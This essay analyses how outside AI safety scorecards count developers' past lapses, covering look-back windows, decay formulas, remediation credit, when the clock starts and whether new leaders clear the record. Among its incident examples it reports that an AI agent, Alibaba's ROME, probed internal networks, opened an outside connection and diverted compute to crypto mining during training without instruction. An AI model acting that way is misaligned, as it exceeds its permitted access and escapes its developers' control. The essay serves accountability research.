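# How long past AI company lapses should count, and what earns credit for putting them right

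## How AI safety grades treat past lapses today

An AI safety grade is a score or letter that an outside body publishes about an AI developer's safety practice. The graders are non-profit organisations, university groups and, in one case, a single researcher. None of them can fine a company or stop a release, so a bad grade affects a company only if readers act on it, and most readers see little more than the letter. Axios reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

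Anyone who gives an AI company a letter grade for safety has to decide how to count its past lapses. A lapse here is an event in which a developer caused or allowed harm or serious danger, or failed to do what it had said it would do for safety. The look-back period is how far back the grader looks for lapses. Within that period, the weight of a lapse can stay constant or shrink, and if it shrinks, its half-life is the time it takes to fall by half. The grader also has to decide whether a new chief executive or a rewritten policy clears the record. Remediation is whatever a developer does after a lapse to repair the harm and prevent a repeat, and remediation credit is the part of the penalty that the grader takes off in return. A recurrence is a later lapse with the same cause or the same failed safeguard, and an escalation factor is the number by which the grader multiplies the penalty for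 it.

The best-known AI safety grade leaves many of these points to its reviewers' judgement, while corporate sentencing and workplace safety have written rules for them.

### From evidence to letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, first published its *AI Safety Index* in November 2024. The fourth edition came out in July 2026, and the institute's website still listed it as the latest in late August. It grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

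The institute's staff first choose indicators, 37 in this edition, and sort them into six domains. Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms covers how models and safeguards perform in practice. Safety Frameworks covers each developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds. The other three are Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing.

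Staff then gather evidence from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. They sent out the survey in April 2026, and five of the nine companies answered it. The evidence goes into grading sheets, which set out the facts about each company under each indicator. The evidence cutoff, after which the grader considers no new information, was 3 June 2026. That day the institute passed the sheets to seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger.

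Each expert grades the domains in their field, giving every company one letter per domain. The letters convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), printed domain scores to two decimals, so readers can check the averaging. xAI's domain scores were 1.18, 0.57, 1.50, 0.40, 1.20 and 2.20, which average 1.175, and its published overall score was 1.17.

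Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so an expert may treat one as decisive and ignore another. The institute also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much a particular incident lowered a company's grade.

The scoring structure limits how much the incident record can affect a company's overall score. The record is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the total. If every expert weighted the nine equally, the record would count for 1/54 of the total, and falling from an A to an F on it would lower a company's score by 4.0/54, or about 0.07 points. OpenAI (2.28) would still be ahead of Google DeepMind (2.01) after such a fall. If every expert let the incident record decide the whole domain, the same fall would lower the score by 4.0/6, or about 0.67 points, enough to move Anthropic (2.66) from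 first place to just below Google DeepMind. The published method allows reviewers to use either weighting.

The evidence cutoff also affects when a lapse counts. The previous edition's cutoff was 8 November 2025, almost seven months before the current edition's. A company with a lapse on 2 June 2026 could have it counted in the July grade, while an identical lapse by a rival on 4 June would not count until the next edition. No rule determines when a lapse stops counting.

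### The incident indicator

Current Harms had no separate indicator for incidents until 2026. Its seven indicators in the Winter 2025 edition were four sets of benchmark results and one each on watermarking, user privacy and protection against fine-tuning that strips out safeguards. For Summer 2026 the institute added "Major Safety Incidents & Response" and an indicator on military use. The incidents indicator covers publicly reported incidents involving a company's AI products "where serious potential or actual harm occurred", and how the company responded, both in each case and in general. The stated questions are whether harm occurred, whether the company disclosed it openly and whether it took corrective action (a specific change to systems, rules or staffing that is meant to prevent a recurrence). The definition sets no time limit on incidents.

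The entries in the Future of Life Institute's sheets run as follows. Many of them concern allegations that no court has tested.

| Company | Incidents in the entry | Dates in the entry or its sources | Response in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers, allegedly working for the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about thirty targets; alleged use of Claude in a strike on a school in Iran | September 2025; February 2026 | Banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report; neither confirmed nor denied a role in the strike |
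| OpenAI | Alleged chatbot help with poisonings and two shootings; lawsuits over two deaths | 2025 and 2026 | An apology and new police-referral rules after one shooting; denied responsibility for the other |
| Google DeepMind | Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm among users of Character.AI and Gemini | 2024 to 2026 | Called Character.AI a separate company; pointed to Gemini's crisis-hotline referrals |
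| Meta | Minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots | Court filings from January 2026 | Disputed the state's account of the evidence |
| xAI | Sexualised images of real people, including children | January 2026 | Blamed users, then announced technical blocks |
| DeepSeek | An open database with over a million records; cyberattacks | 2025 and 2026 | Closed the database, never replied to the researchers who found it |
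| Z.ai | Collection of user data beyond what users had authorised | 2025 and 2026 | No immediate comment |
| Alibaba Cloud | An AI agent mined cryptocurrency during a training run | 2025 and 2026 | Described the episode in a research paper |
| Mistral | Hackers stole 450 code repositories | May 2026 | Confirmed a breach, said core systems were unaffected |

At the cutoff, the newest of these was a few weeks old. The oldest, a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, was at least seventeen months old. The sheets contain no guidance on whether reviewers should give the older case less weight.

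The dates are unreliable. DeepSeek's entry puts a wave of cyberattacks in January 2026 but cites a Reuters report from January 2025. Z.ai's entry cites a 2026 article for a finding that the earlier privacy sheet attributes to 2025. The entry on the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine is dated 2026, although the bibliography lists a newspaper article on his case from August 2025. These errors hardly matter without a look-back period, but under a one-year limit, whether the attacks on DeepSeek counted would depend on which date was right. For lawsuits, the limit would also have to specify whether it runs from the harm, the filing or the settlement, which can be years apart.

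xAI's entry is the odd one. It covers the images that the company's chatbot Grok produced in January 2026 and none of Grok's incidents from 2025. Age cannot be the reason, given the 2024 lawsuit in Google's entry. The Winter 2025 edition did not deal with them as lapses in Current Harms either. Its sheet on system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, mentioned a Grok incident of May 2025 to explain why xAI had started to publish those prompts, so there the lapse appeared as the background to a good practice. Perhaps the staff who compiled the 2026 sheet thought the earlier incidents fell short of "serious" harm. The method chapter has no test for seriousness, though, and no published rule accounts for the omission.

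According to the institute, documented real-world harms lowered the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks. Yet OpenAI, which had the longest entry in the new indicator, rose from C- to C in Current Harms between the two editions, and Anthropic rose from C+ to B-. Meta fell from D+ to D-, and xAI had an F both times. The panel and the benchmark results also changed, so the effect of the incidents can't be isolated from these grades. But the grades do rule out a simple link between the length of a company's entry and whether its grade rose or fell.

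### Credit for putting things right

The sheets describe companies' responses in short narratives, largely in the companies' own words. Some entries also include sceptical views. Critics thought Anthropic's report on the hacking campaign had too little technical detail to be verified, and journalists found that Grok's standalone app still produced the images after xAI had announced its blocks. There is no scale for the quality of a response and no set amount of credit. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

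Reviewers still gave credit, most clearly in Alibaba's case. During a routine training run, the company's ROME agent probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, all without being instructed to. Alibaba's firewall caught this, but the research team had not noticed. The researchers then described the incident in a paper, and reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed it", according to the institute's summary.

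The basis for the credit is unclear. The entry contains no root-cause analysis, which would trace the lapse past its immediate trigger to the conditions that made it possible. It also has no corrective action specific to ROME and no independent review by people Alibaba does not control. Besides an account of the incident, it lists general emergency measures (the ability to roll a model back within twelve hours, a drill in the past year, a duty roster) under the label of a company survey. Alibaba did not answer that survey, and the list matches, almost item for item, the one Z.ai gave in its Winter 2025 response, so it may well have ended up in the wrong company's row.

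OpenAI's entry on the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada lists several changes that bear directly on the lapse, including looser criteria for referring users to the police and a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. The published summary of reviewers' comments on Current Harms includes no praise for these changes. Eight people died in that shooting, and nobody reported an injury from ROME, so reviewers may have had good reason to judge the two cases differently. But how severe a lapse was and how well the company responded are separate questions, and a single letter grade with no breakdown combines them.

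Companies arguably deserve some credit even when the evidence is this thin. The indicator draws on publicly reported incidents, and Alibaba's and Anthropic's became public largely because the companies wrote them up. If disclosure only lowered a developer's grade, a developer that cared about its grade would keep quiet.

### Past conduct elsewhere in the grade

Lapses also enter through other indicators, which cover different periods. Governance and Accountability includes a company's track record with whistleblowers. In the Summer 2026 edition, reviewers faulted Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. The Winter 2025 sheets trace the case to press reports from December 2021, so the lapse was about four and a half years old at the Summer 2026 cutoff. The sheet on military use goes back to the terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Withdrawn promises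 to pause development count under Safety Frameworks, where Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which one reviewer accused it of having "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Across the whole index, the effective look-back runs from a few months to more than a decade, depending on what the staff who compiled each sheet chose to include. The method chapter has no look-back period, no reset rule that would clear the record after a change of leaders or policies, and no escalation factor. The institute defends the discretion it gives reviewers on the ground that experts can stress what they judge most critical, though it admits that this freedom is in tension with consistency between reviewers. The defence has some merit, because incidents as different as a stolen code repository and a mass shooting would fit badly into a points table, and a poor formula applied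 consistently could produce worse grades than seven informed people would. But companies still cannot tell when an old lapse will stop counting, and readers cannot tell whether it already has.

The Future of Life Institute lists two other graders as related work. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates and ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and it updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Because SaferAI rates a policy document, a lapse has no obvious way to affect the rating. A developer could break its own framework and keep its rating as long as the text stayed good. The institute's summary of the indicators does mention incidents under risk governance, but as something a company should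 disclose.

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it covers no incidents from 2026. Readers can easily miss an unplanned evidence cutoff like this when a scorecard stays online after its author has stopped revising it. The institute's brief account does not describe a look-back period, a reset rule or an escalation factor for either project, though the projects' own documentation may.

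### Prediction and accountability

Choosing a look-back period is difficult partly because graders use past lapses for two purposes. One is to predict what the company will do next. The other is to hold the company accountable, so that it and its competitors have a reason to avoid the next lapse. The Future of Life Institute has both purposes in mind. It treats lapses as evidence when it describes the incident indicator as a "reality check" on the safety behaviour that companies claim. It also wrote in the Winter 2025 edition that the index aims to "strengthen incentives for responsible development", which depends on lapses having consequences.

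According to the Summer 2026 sheet, twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account. The user opened a second account and, eight months after the ban, carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI then apologised and changed its rules for referring users to the police.

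Suppose a grader wants to predict whether OpenAI will again fail to report a user whom its own staff consider dangerous. OpenAI made its earlier decision not to report under a threshold it has since replaced. After about a year of referrals under the new rules, those referrals are better evidence than the old decision, provided outsiders can see them. A look-back of about a year might then be enough for prediction. If OpenAI keeps the referrals secret, the old decision remains the best evidence available, and the look-back has to be longer.

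Now suppose the grader wants to penalize the lapse itself. Changing a threshold afterwards does not make eight deaths less serious. With two editions a year, a one-year look-back means two lower grades, while a five-year look-back means ten. Equal weighting implies a loss of about 0.07 points per edition, so the totals are about 0.15 and 0.74. A developer deciding today whether to adopt a stricter referral rule would weigh the staff time and user complaints about privacy against the whole run of lower grades. If the penalty ended on the day the company fixed its rules, it could wait for a disaster and avoid the penalty by fixing them afterwards. This assumes that companies care about their grades. If they don't, the case for the longer period is much weaker, and prediction is the only purpose left for counting past lapses.

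A lapse can also stay relevant to prediction for longer than it does to accountability. ROME's cryptocurrency mining hurt nobody, as far as anyone has reported, and a grader concerned only with accountability could reasonably drop it after an edition or two. But the conditions that allowed an agent to reach an outside network during a training run stay relevant to later runs until somebody shows that Alibaba has removed them.

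## How the weight of a lapse should fall with time

To count old lapses for less than recent ones, a grader needs a rule for how fast a lapse's weight falls and a date from which to measure its age. Most possible rules are versions of three basic ones. In the formulas below, t is the lapse's age in months and w(t) is its weight, which starts at 1. The grader multiplies the lapse's original penalty by this weight.

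- Fixed window: w(t) = 1 until t reaches T, the end of the look-back period, and 0 from then on.
- Linear decline: w(t) = 1 − t/T until t reaches T, and 0 from then on.
- Exponential decline: w(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life.

A lapse that is 18 months old still has its full weight of 1 under a 24-month window. Under linear decline over the same 24 months, it weighs 1 − 18/24, or 0.25. With a half-life of 12 months, it weighs 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35. The same lapse can count four times as much under one rule as under another, even when everyone agrees on how bad it was.

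| Age in months | Fixed window, 24 months | Linear decline, 24 months | Exponential decline, 12-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The schedules differ partly in their total harshness. Over its whole life, a lapse counts for the equivalent of 24 months at full weight under the fixed window, 12 months under linear decline and about 17 months under exponential decline (the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A grader who wants the same total penalty as the 24-month window, but spread more gradually, would need linear decline over 48 months or exponential decline with a half-life of about 16.6 months.

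### What each rule rewards

Under a fixed 24-month window, a lapse counts in full until the window ends and then stops counting, so a company gets no credit for its first 23 months of good conduct. This gives companies a reason to dispute dates. If a lapse built up over several months, moving its official date back by a few weeks can take it off the record a whole edition early. The main advantage of a fixed window is that anyone can check it with a calendar.

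Under linear decline, a lapse loses the same 1/24 of its original weight each month, so its weight never drops suddenly. Exponential decline takes off the most at the start. With a 12-month half-life, a lapse loses 0.29 of its original weight in the first six months and only 0.10 between months 18 and 24. The weight never quite reaches zero, but this is less harsh than it sounds, because even a company that lapsed once a year forever would never have a total weight above 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on approaches 2). For the same reason, a company with ten years of annual lapses gets nearly the same total as one with three, so a grader who cares about chronic records has to account for them separately.

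Under exponential decline, the ratio between two companies' penalties stays the same as long as neither has a new lapse, so neither can overtake the other just by waiting. Under a fixed window or linear decline, their order can reverse even without a new lapse.

The most tempting way to game any of these rules is to hide a lapse while it ages. Suppose the clock starts at the event and the company hides the lapse for six months. It avoids 25% of the total penalty under the fixed window, 29% under exponential decline, and 44% under linear decline, which puts more of the penalty in the early months. If the company hides the lapse for two years, it avoids 75% of the penalty under exponential decline and all of it under the other two rules. Linear decline therefore does worst against short delays and no better than the fixed window against long ones, even though it looks like the moderate choice.

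None of the three formulas includes a term for what the company does after a lapse. A developer that repairs nothing therefore gets the same discount as one that rebuilds its safeguards, unless the grader ties the timing of the discount to the repair.

### Where a rate of decline could come from

When a grade is meant to hold a company accountable, the grader can decide what total penalty seems deserved, then choose a window or half-life that produces it. This is a judgement about deterrence and fairness that data can't settle. For a grade meant to predict future lapses, the weight of a past lapse should fall about as fast as the risk of another one, which someone could in principle measure.

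In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, the criminologists Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) measured how long a person with an arrest record has to stay out of trouble before the record stops being useful to an employer. Employers and regulators had been picking round numbers. Seven years was common, and Blumstein and Nakamura guessed that this was because five seemed too short and ten too long.

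They obtained the records of more than 88,000 people first arrested as adults in New York State in 1980, covering the next 27 years. For each year after that arrest, they calculated the hazard, which is the number of people with a new arrest that year divided by the number who had had no new arrest before it. Then they looked for when the hazard fell to the arrest rate of New Yorkers of the same age. The general population includes people with long records, so matching its arrest rate is not a demanding standard.

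| Offence at first arrest | Age 16 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

The yearly chance of arrest at the crossing point was close to 10% in every group. In the stricter comparison, with people who had never been arrested, the curves came close but did not meet, even after 20 years. An employer therefore has to decide how much extra risk to tolerate. For people first arrested at 18, an employer who wanted 95% confidence that the extra risk was within five percentage points would need to see 4.8 clean years after a property offence and 8.0 after a violent one. An employer who accepted the best estimate could use 4.2 and 7.0 years.

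Blumstein and Nakamura acknowledged that their data covered only one year's arrests in one state, New York, and missed arrests elsewhere. Earlier studies had found that roughly 8% to 10% of released prisoners were arrested again in another state, so the true periods are somewhat longer. In their shorter account for officials, the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), they called the findings preliminary and noted that they had counted new arrests for almost any crime, not only repeats of the original one. A grader who asks whether a developer will repeat a particular lapse is asking a narrower question.

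The years in the table probably don't apply to companies. The people in the study were 16 to 20 at first arrest, and people commit fewer crimes as they grow older than that. AI developers have no comparable process, and their opportunities for a lapse may well grow with time as their systems become more capable and reach more users. There is also no obvious comparison group with a clean record, because the Future of Life Institute's latest sheets list at least one incident for each of the nine companies. Nine is also a very small sample, when the smallest group in the table had 169 people. And police record an arrest whether or not the suspect cooperates, while outsiders often learn of an AI lapse only because the developer wrote it up.

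The procedure applies to AI companies better than the results do. It requires the grader to state a comparison risk and a tolerance, and it allows the look-back period to vary with the type of lapse. A robbery at age 18 took about twice as long as a burglary to lose its predictive value. Using one look-back period for stolen code, leaked user data and chatbot conversations that ended in a death would ignore such differences.

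### How little a quiet year proves

Some of the fall in the risk of rearrest would happen even if nobody reformed. The most persistent offenders tend to be arrested again early, which removes them from the group with no new arrests. Many of the people still in that group after five years were low risk all along. Similarly, a period without lapses at an AI developer is evidence about what kind of developer it is, even if nobody there changed anything. The strength of that evidence depends on how often lapses normally happen.

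If lapses occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of going y years without one is e^(−ry). At an average of one lapse a year, the chance of a clean year is 37%, and the chance of three clean years in a row is 5%. If nine developers all had this rate, the chance that at least one would have a clean year is 98%. On average about three would, and a grader who raised their grades for it would be rewarding luck.

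The formula also shows which lapse rates a grader can rule out after a quiet spell. At the usual 95% confidence level, one year without a lapse rules out only rates above three a year, and three years rule out rates above one a year. Real lapses probably come in clusters, since one weak safeguard can fail several times in a month, and clustering leaves even more years without a lapse at the same average rate. Concealment also makes more years look clean. If half of all lapses never come to light, a developer that averages one lapse a year will appear to have none in 61% of years.

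The same arithmetic can produce a half-life. Suppose a company announces a fix after a lapse, and the grader gives the fix a 50% chance of working. Lapses of that kind will continue at one a year if the fix fails, and fall to one every five years if it works. (These rates are invented for the example.) After one year without such a lapse, the probability that the fix failed drops from 50% to 31%. It drops to 17% after two years and 8% after three. The odds of failure (the probability that the fix failed divided by the probability that it worked) halve every ln 2/(1 − 0.2) years, or about every 10 months.

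That justifies exponential decline on more than convenience, since it is the result when a grader updates at a constant rate on time without a lapse. The half-life should then depend on the difference between the lapse rate with a bad fix and the rate with a good one. If both rates are half as high, or if outsiders learn of only half the lapses, the half-life doubles to about 21 months. For a disaster that would happen once in ten years with a failed fix and once in fifty with a working one, the half-life is 8.7 years. The rarest lapses are often the most serious, and for them the passing of time is close to worthless as evidence, so a grader would have to look at the fix itself.

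### How long organisations remember

The calculation above treats the risk after a fix as constant, but an organisation may become more careful after a lapse and then slacken again. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops this idea from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then tests it on the firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

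Forty-eight of the 146 drug makers had a serious error in those years, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such errors could lead to a drug's withdrawal on safety grounds, a refusal of approval or a new boxed warning on a label. After an error, firms filed fewer patent applications, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers interpreted this as a shift in attention from innovation to safety. Over time the shift reversed, and the weaker focus on safety led to later errors. The causes of forgetting they list include staff turnover, reorganisation, pressure from investors, new executives, and complacency after a long period without serious errors.

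Complacency complicates every rule in this section. A grader who gives a lapse less weight because nothing has happened since may be doing so just as the company becomes less careful. The evidence for this is indirect, because patents and trials show where a firm puts its effort, and a firm could patent less without its drugs becoming any safer. A grader also couldn't simply assume that AI companies forget at the same speed as drug firms, where a single product takes years to develop.

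Evidence from rocket launches looks more encouraging. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch satellites and shuttles into orbit. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches across nine countries from 1957 to 2004 (strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*). They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failure faded more slowly. Desai said that knowledge from failure "stuck around for years" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

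His main illustration compares a near miss on the space shuttle Atlantis with the loss of Columbia. On the Atlantis flight, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission went ahead and NASA did little to follow it up. When insulation struck Columbia, seven people died, and the investigation recommended 29 changes. On this account, organisations learn from events they regard as failures, and they often don't see harmless accidents that way. Alibaba's ROME incident was apparently harmless, which is a reason for graders to give it a lighter penalty, but possibly also to reduce that penalty more slowly, because the company had less pressure to learn from it.

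The launch result relies on a statistical method that can find learning where there is none. The method, which Madsen and Desai and several other teams used, relates the chance of failure on each attempt to the running totals of past successes and failures. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested this standard method on 1,000 random attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could take place. It still found a statistically significant effect. Each past failure appeared to lower the chance of the next one by about three percentage points, which is more than the true failure rate.

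The reason is that if you divide the record at each failure, every completed stretch consists of successes followed by one failure. Failure therefore always coincides with the highest count of successes in its stretch, so in the regression, successes appear to make failure more likely and past failures appear to bring the risk back down. The running totals also drift in a way that breaks the usual significance test. In the random data, results that should pass the test 5% of the time passed it closer to half the time.

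Bennett and Snyder then applied a corrected method to liver transplants to test how one operation's outcome affected the next few. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely. They did not rerun the launch data, so they have not shown that Madsen and Desai were wrong, but an estimate of how slowly lessons fade is unreliable if the evidence for learning is weak.

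This suggests that graders should reduce the weight of a lapse slowly, or at least not quickly. As a reasonable precaution, the weight could fall exponentially to a floor of, say, 0.25 and stay there until the developer shows that the repaired safeguard still works. The floor deals with complacency better than any choice of half-life.

### Rules in use

US corporate sentencing and rules on repeat workplace violations both use fixed look-back periods. Two other systems are more like an AI grader because they keep a running score as incidents occur.

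RepRisk sells data on companies' exposure to environmental, social and governance problems, drawn from outside reports instead of companies' own statements. It does not verify the allegations. The algorithm behind its index is proprietary, but a sample of RepRisk's *Company Report* gives some idea of how the index behaves. The sample company has a current score of 21, down one point over the past 30 days, and a peak of 89. The report also charts the past two years. At one point a month, the fall from 89 to 21 would have taken 68 months. If the peak lies within the two years of the chart, the score fell much faster at first than it does now, which is closer to exponential than to linear decline. One sample can't establish the formula, and new incidents may have held the score up at times.

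RepRisk prints a company's peak score beside its current one, so a customer can see both that the company was once in serious trouble and that the trouble has receded. AI safety graders could copy this layout without knowing the formula behind the scores. A grade that gave only the declining figure would leave out the earlier trouble.

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) uses its Safety Measurement System to decide which truck and bus companies need attention. Earlier versions of the method multiplied a violation by 3 if it was less than six months old, by 2 if it was between six and twelve months old, and by 1 if it was between one and two years old. After two years it no longer counted. Scaled so that a new violation weighs 1, an 18-month-old one weighed 0.33, between the linear and exponential results in the worked case. This method divides a linear decline into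 three steps, which keeps some of a fixed window's ease of checking but makes the weight drop suddenly three times, by a smaller amount each time, instead of all at once.

Since then FMCSA (2024) has listed "Greater Focus on Recent Violations" among seven changes to the system. A grader who wants to borrow the weights should use the current edition of FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), version 3.21, which the agency revised in May 2026. The agency's way of making changes is also worth copying. For 90 days before it settled the new method, each carrier could log in and see its results under the proposal. AI developers have had no such preview of how a look-back rule would affect them.

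The analogy is limited because there may be far less data on an AI developer. Inspectors can stop trucks at the roadside without the owner's consent, and a large carrier collects enough inspections in two years for that period to reflect real changes in how the company behaves. An AI developer may have two or three known lapses in the same time, and the quiet-year arithmetic shows that so few are weak evidence of a trend.

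*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation, built at Stanford, in which six AI providers respond to benchmarks, customers, investors, the media and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds. The model counts serious incidents only from the last 15 rounds. Its builders chose that cutoff as an assumption, so it gives a grader no evidence for a 15-month look-back. The paper also describes the whole model as a way to generate hypotheses, not to make predictions.

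### Months or model releases

Months are easy to count but are only a rough measure of a company's opportunities to repeat a lapse. A developer that releases nothing for a year has had little chance to repeat a lapse in its release testing, so its clean year is weaker evidence of improvement than a clean year from a rival that released six models. Counting releases instead would correct for this, but the evidence would still build slowly. If each release has a one-in-five chance of repeating the lapse, a developer has a 33% chance of getting through five releases without repeating it, and that probability falls below 5% only after 14 releases.

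However, a company could inflate its number of releases by splitting one launch into several or counting every small variant of a model. Worse, counting releases would encourage companies to rush, because a developer that hurried out four models would clear its record, while one that held a model back over safety concerns would keep its old lapse at full weight.

Many lapses also have nothing to do with releases. ROME broke out of its limits during training, and OpenAI's failure to alert the Canadian police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting was a decision about a user's account. For a lapse like OpenAI's, the natural unit is the number of dangerous accounts that staff have since reviewed. The motor carrier system has a similar problem because trucks cover very different distances, so it uses a "utilization factor" to adjust for how heavily a carrier uses its vehicles. There is no comparable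 public measure for AI developers.

A workable compromise is to require both time and relevant releases before a lapse counts for less. Let t be the time since the lapse, h the half-life, n the number of relevant releases since the lapse, and m the number of releases that the grader considers equal to one half-life. The weight is then 2^(−s), where s is the smaller of t/h and n/m. With h = 12 months and m = 2 releases, a developer with one release in 18 months has s = 0.5 and a weight of 0.71, compared with 0.35 if only time counted. A developer that rushes out six releases in three months has s = 0.25 and a weight of 0.84, the same as if only time counted. A drawback is that a developer that holds a model back waits longer than it would under a pure calendar rule. The grader can reduce this problem by counting an outside test of the repaired safeguard as equivalent to a release.

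### When the clock starts

In June 2026, OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. A grader could measure the lapse's age from any of those months, or from the month OpenAI completes a remedy. The table assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI completes one in December 2026 and that the grader's evidence cutoff is in December 2027.

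| Clock starts at | Age at cutoff | Linear decline, 24 months | Exponential decline, 12-month half-life | Leaves a 24-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, June 2026 | 18 months | 0.25 | 0.35 | June 2028 |
| Discovery, August 2026 | 16 months | 0.33 | 0.40 | August 2028 |
| Notice to the government, September 2026 | 15 months | 0.38 | 0.42 | September 2028 |
| Completed remedy, December 2026 (assumed) | 12 months | 0.50 | 0.50 | December 2028 |

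Under linear decline, choosing the later starting point doubles the lapse's weight. Under the fixed window, the starting point makes no difference at this cutoff, but with a cutoff in July 2028 it would determine whether the lapse counted.

If the clock starts on the date of the event, later statements can't change when it started. Of the possible starting dates, this one also most favors a company that finds or reports its lapses late. In OpenAI's case, three months of the penalty would have expired by September, before the government had heard of the matter. Those months account for 13% of the total penalty under the fixed window, 16% under exponential decline and 23% under linear decline. Three months is short, and nothing suggests that OpenAI waited for this reason. But the same rule would let a company that concealed a lapse for two years escape most or all of the penalty.

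If the weight of a lapse starts to fall only when the lapse is discovered, a company isn't rewarded for poor monitoring. But the company usually supplies the discovery date, and a large organisation can discover the same lapse several times. An engineer might see an odd log entry, a security team might confirm it, and an executive might read the report weeks later. A company that could choose among these dates would choose the one that suited it.

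The date of disclosure is the hardest starting point to exploit, because a lapse's weight doesn't begin to fall while the company keeps quiet. Notice to a government may be confidential, and a grader who works from public sources can count a lapse only once it is public, so the practical choice is the date of publication. The company still gains from delay, because in the meantime it raises money and wins customers with a better grade than it deserves. Counting from disclosure gives prompt and late disclosure the same total penalty, so a grader who wants promptness has to add a reward for it.

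The gap from June to August is evidence of how well OpenAI monitored its own systems, and the gap from August to September is evidence of how quickly it told those affected. With only the months known, the second gap could be anything from a day to almost two months, which may be the difference between prompt notice and a second lapse. Graders should record full dates for each stage, even if they count the lapse's age from only one of them.

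For prediction, the best time to start reducing a lapse's weight is when the company completes its remedy. Until the company has removed the conditions behind the lapse, the passage of time gives little reason to expect anything different, so the weight should stay at 1. This rule also gives the company a reason to finish the work. Someone other than the company should confirm the completion date, or companies will claim completion too soon. The rule also needs a provision for lapses that a company denies. A developer that disputes its responsibility for a death, for example, may never announce a remedy, and the weight would then never fall. In such cases the grader could start reducing the weight from publication, with a longer half-life, and switch to the remedy date if a remedy appears.

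Where a remedy exists, the clock should start when the remedy is complete or the lapse becomes public, whichever is later. Otherwise a company could repair a lapse in secret, wait two years and disclose it after the penalty had expired. In the Medicare case, the clock would start in December 2026, given the assumed dates and provided the incident is public by then. The lapse could not have affected the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, even if the access took place before the 3 June cutoff, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known of it.

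## Whether new leaders, owners or policies clear the record

A half-life gradually reduces the weight of an old lapse, while a reset would remove some or all of it at once. The argument for a reset is that a company with new leaders, a new owner or a new policy is no longer the company that lapsed.

The case for clearing the record is clearest when one person made the decision. If a chief executive overrules the safety staff, releases a model too early and loses the job over it, that decision is weak evidence of what the successor will do. A permanent record would also give the successor less reason to pay for repairs, and might put off a buyer who would have run the company better.

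The case against clearing the record is that most of the company is still there. Investors still want the next model out before a rival's, the engineers have the same deadlines and bonuses, and the monitoring system misses whatever it missed before. The controlling shareholder may be the person who pushed for the early release. The company also keeps any money it made from the lapse. If a dismissal cleared the record, a developer could dismiss an executive a week before a grader's evidence cutoff and start the next edition with a clean record.

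Which case is right depends partly on whether companies behave better after replacing their leaders. Most of the research instead measures whether outsiders trust the company again, which is easier to observe.

### Regained trust

Much of this research uses financial restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Gomulya and Boeker (2014), in *How firms respond to financial restatement*, studied 352 US companies that restated their earnings downwards between 2003 and 2006. They paired each with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not restated. Within two years, 110 of the restating companies had replaced their chief executive, against 56 of the others. (These figures leave out retirements, illness and moves to other posts.)

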